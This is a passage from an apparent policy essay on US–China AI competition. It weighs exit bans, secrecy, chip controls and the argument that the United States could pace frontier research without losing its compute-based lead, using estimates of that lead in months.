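Restricting researchers' movement harms liberty much more than chip controls do. A company that can't buy chips loses money, but a researcher who can't leave the country may miss a parent's funeral without having done anything wrong. China's restrictions now also apply to relatives who have never worked in AI. In *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, Pandey reports analysts' concerns about how broad the rules are. Democracies use milder measures, such as noncompete agreements, but these also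 protect an employer's or a country's lead by making people poorer and less free.

Governments can also hire researchers themselves. At $330,000 a year, the median cost Cottier and colleagues used for a researcher, 100 researchers would cost $33 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in less than eight hours. The best-known researchers would cost far more. Even so, a small expert staff, like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, lets a government test models itself. Hiring on this scale wouldn't slow down the companies, but compute audits would be little use without people who understand the findings.

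### Protecting research secrets

The case for secrecy is stronger if know-how is scarce. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead is an illusion if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it overnight. He cites a RAND report that found laboratories would probably need government help to keep out a hostile state.

Securing a finished model's weights does little harm to science, since outsiders would not have had access to them anyway. Restricting papers and conversations does much more harm. FlashAttention, Muon and the transformer all spread through open publication, and American companies benefited as much as anyone. A company that barred staff who had trained in China would exclude many of the best researchers in the United States, and might send them to work for the competitor it is worried about.

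### What each measure achieves

The value of each measure depends on which input is limiting. The table assumes that the government can enforce it:

| Measure | If compute is limiting | If talent is limiting | If they are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | Slows a rival's research a great deal | Slows research little, but leaves fewer chips to run models | Does little when shallow and a lot when deep, and leaves researchers idle |
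| Thresholds and compute audits | Cover the developers that matter | Miss small teams with better methods | Cover the leaders but miss those who copy them |
| Attracting researchers | Adds people to the queue for chips | Speeds up research most | Helps if the number of chips grows too |
| Stopping researchers from leaving | Protects little beyond secrets | Keeps the scarcest input, until young people leave early | Keeps researchers who may have too few chips |
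| Protecting secrets | Adds a few months to a lead | Protects most of a lead | Makes a lead in chips last longer |

Under the formula from the section on economic models, if compute and labour have equal weights, a rival that loses a third of its research compute loses 20% of its research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 18% at 1 and 17% at 2.58. Whether chips and researchers are complements therefore makes little difference for a measure the size of the November rule. The weights matter more. At an elasticity of 1, the loss is 24% if compute has a weight of two-thirds and 13% if it has a weight of one-third.

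The damage from a much deeper cut, however, depends heavily on the elasticity, as the earlier example of a company losing 90% of its chips showed. A government considering a near-total ban needs to know how well researchers can make up for missing chips, and the studies disagree about this.

The formula leaves out the chips that run finished models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the historian Chris Miller suggests that the argument for chip controls is shifting from preventing a dangerous training run to limiting how much work a country can do with AI. By that reasoning, the controls would be worth having even if they did not slow Chinese research.

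### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States could pace AI development without being overtaken by China, which is a common objection to safety rules. By pacing, he means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping research compute, while continuing to deploy AI. He thinks America's real advantage is having nine times as much compute as China, which would take years to match, rather than having models that are a few months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had made a similar case based on a tenfold compute advantage.

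Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. With equal weights for compute and talent, the formula gives similar results for this compute advantage, multiplying research effort by 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.9 at 1 and by 2.1 at 2.58. But if talent mattered much more and compute had a weight of only 0.2, the factor at an elasticity of 1 would be 1.3, and the American laboratory could not slow down much without losing its lead.

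Parrack's point about deployment is less sensitive to this. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half for research and half to run models. If the United States has nine units and uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 units left to run models, 17 times as much as China. Copying a model wouldn't give China the chips to run it on. The comparison assumes the two countries' models are about equally good. Even then, having more AI defenders than a rival has attackers doesn't guarantee safety when an attacker needs only one weakness.

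ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes it possible to estimate what a slowdown would cost. It cites work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This should give them a lead of about 13 months, of which distillation takes back about half. If the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, these are the leads before any distillation:

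| American advantage in compute | Lead |
|---|---|
| 3× | 5 months |
| 5× | 8 months |
| 9× | 10 months |
| 16× | 13 months |

Halving American research compute would shorten the country's lead by a little over three months, which looks acceptable. Larsen and Dean propose a deeper cut. In their example, a company reduces capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, a factor of 3.4, which would shorten the lead by nearly six months. If the United States started with a 16-fold compute advantage, it would still lead by about seven months before accounting for distillation, but it would have almost no lead if it started with Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage for a single laboratory. How far the United States can pace its research without losing its lead therefore depends on which ratio is right.

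The estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Part of China's progress comes from distilling American models, so a slower American frontier gives Chinese developers less to learn from. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count this as an advantage of acting alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, conclude that we should ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown, not how large it is now. Distillation can't put China ahead, so it becomes less useful as China gets closer, and further progress then depends on China's own chips and researchers.

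Parrack also suggests that pacing might cause no overall delay, because haste leads to setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The point is fair, but the evidence comes mainly from one company, and a slower company can have accidents too.

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep competing. By Parrack's ratio, China has at most a tenth of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. A pooled Chinese project could therefore have about as much compute as the largest American laboratory, and the 3.5-fold advantage would mostly disappear. But China would have to stop using its chips for everything else, and its rival companies would have to share their best people and methods. Google's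 experience suggests that this is hard even within one company.

Export controls might also fail while the United States is holding back. In Rhodium Group's worst case, the compute advantage falls to threefold by 2030, which by the table gives a five-month lead before accounting for distillation. This is the most serious of the three objections because the argument depends on an advantage that the United States would have to keep defending. That dependence also explains why Anthropic wants tighter controls while its chief executive calls for pacing, although tighter controls would also hurt Anthropic's competitors.

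The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A lead is hard to measure in months, and leaders who fear losing may never think they have enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China's leaders won't sign any agreement that keeps their country permanently in second place, so an American lead large enough to make the United States comfortable with pacing could also make a deal harder to reach.

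Parrack's proposal would also be hard to carry out. He suggests that the United States could set its research compute at, say, twice China's and still extend its lead, but this requires knowing how much China has. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria put China's total at about 2 million H100 equivalents, counting Chinese-designed chips and rented compute, compared with more than 30 million for the United States. A month later, ChinaTalk estimated that 1.2 million rented chips made up a fifth of China's total, which implied a total of about 6 million. That figure may be higher because it included Nvidia chips already in China. If American officials aimed for twice China's research compute but relied on the lower figure, they would end up with a third less than China.
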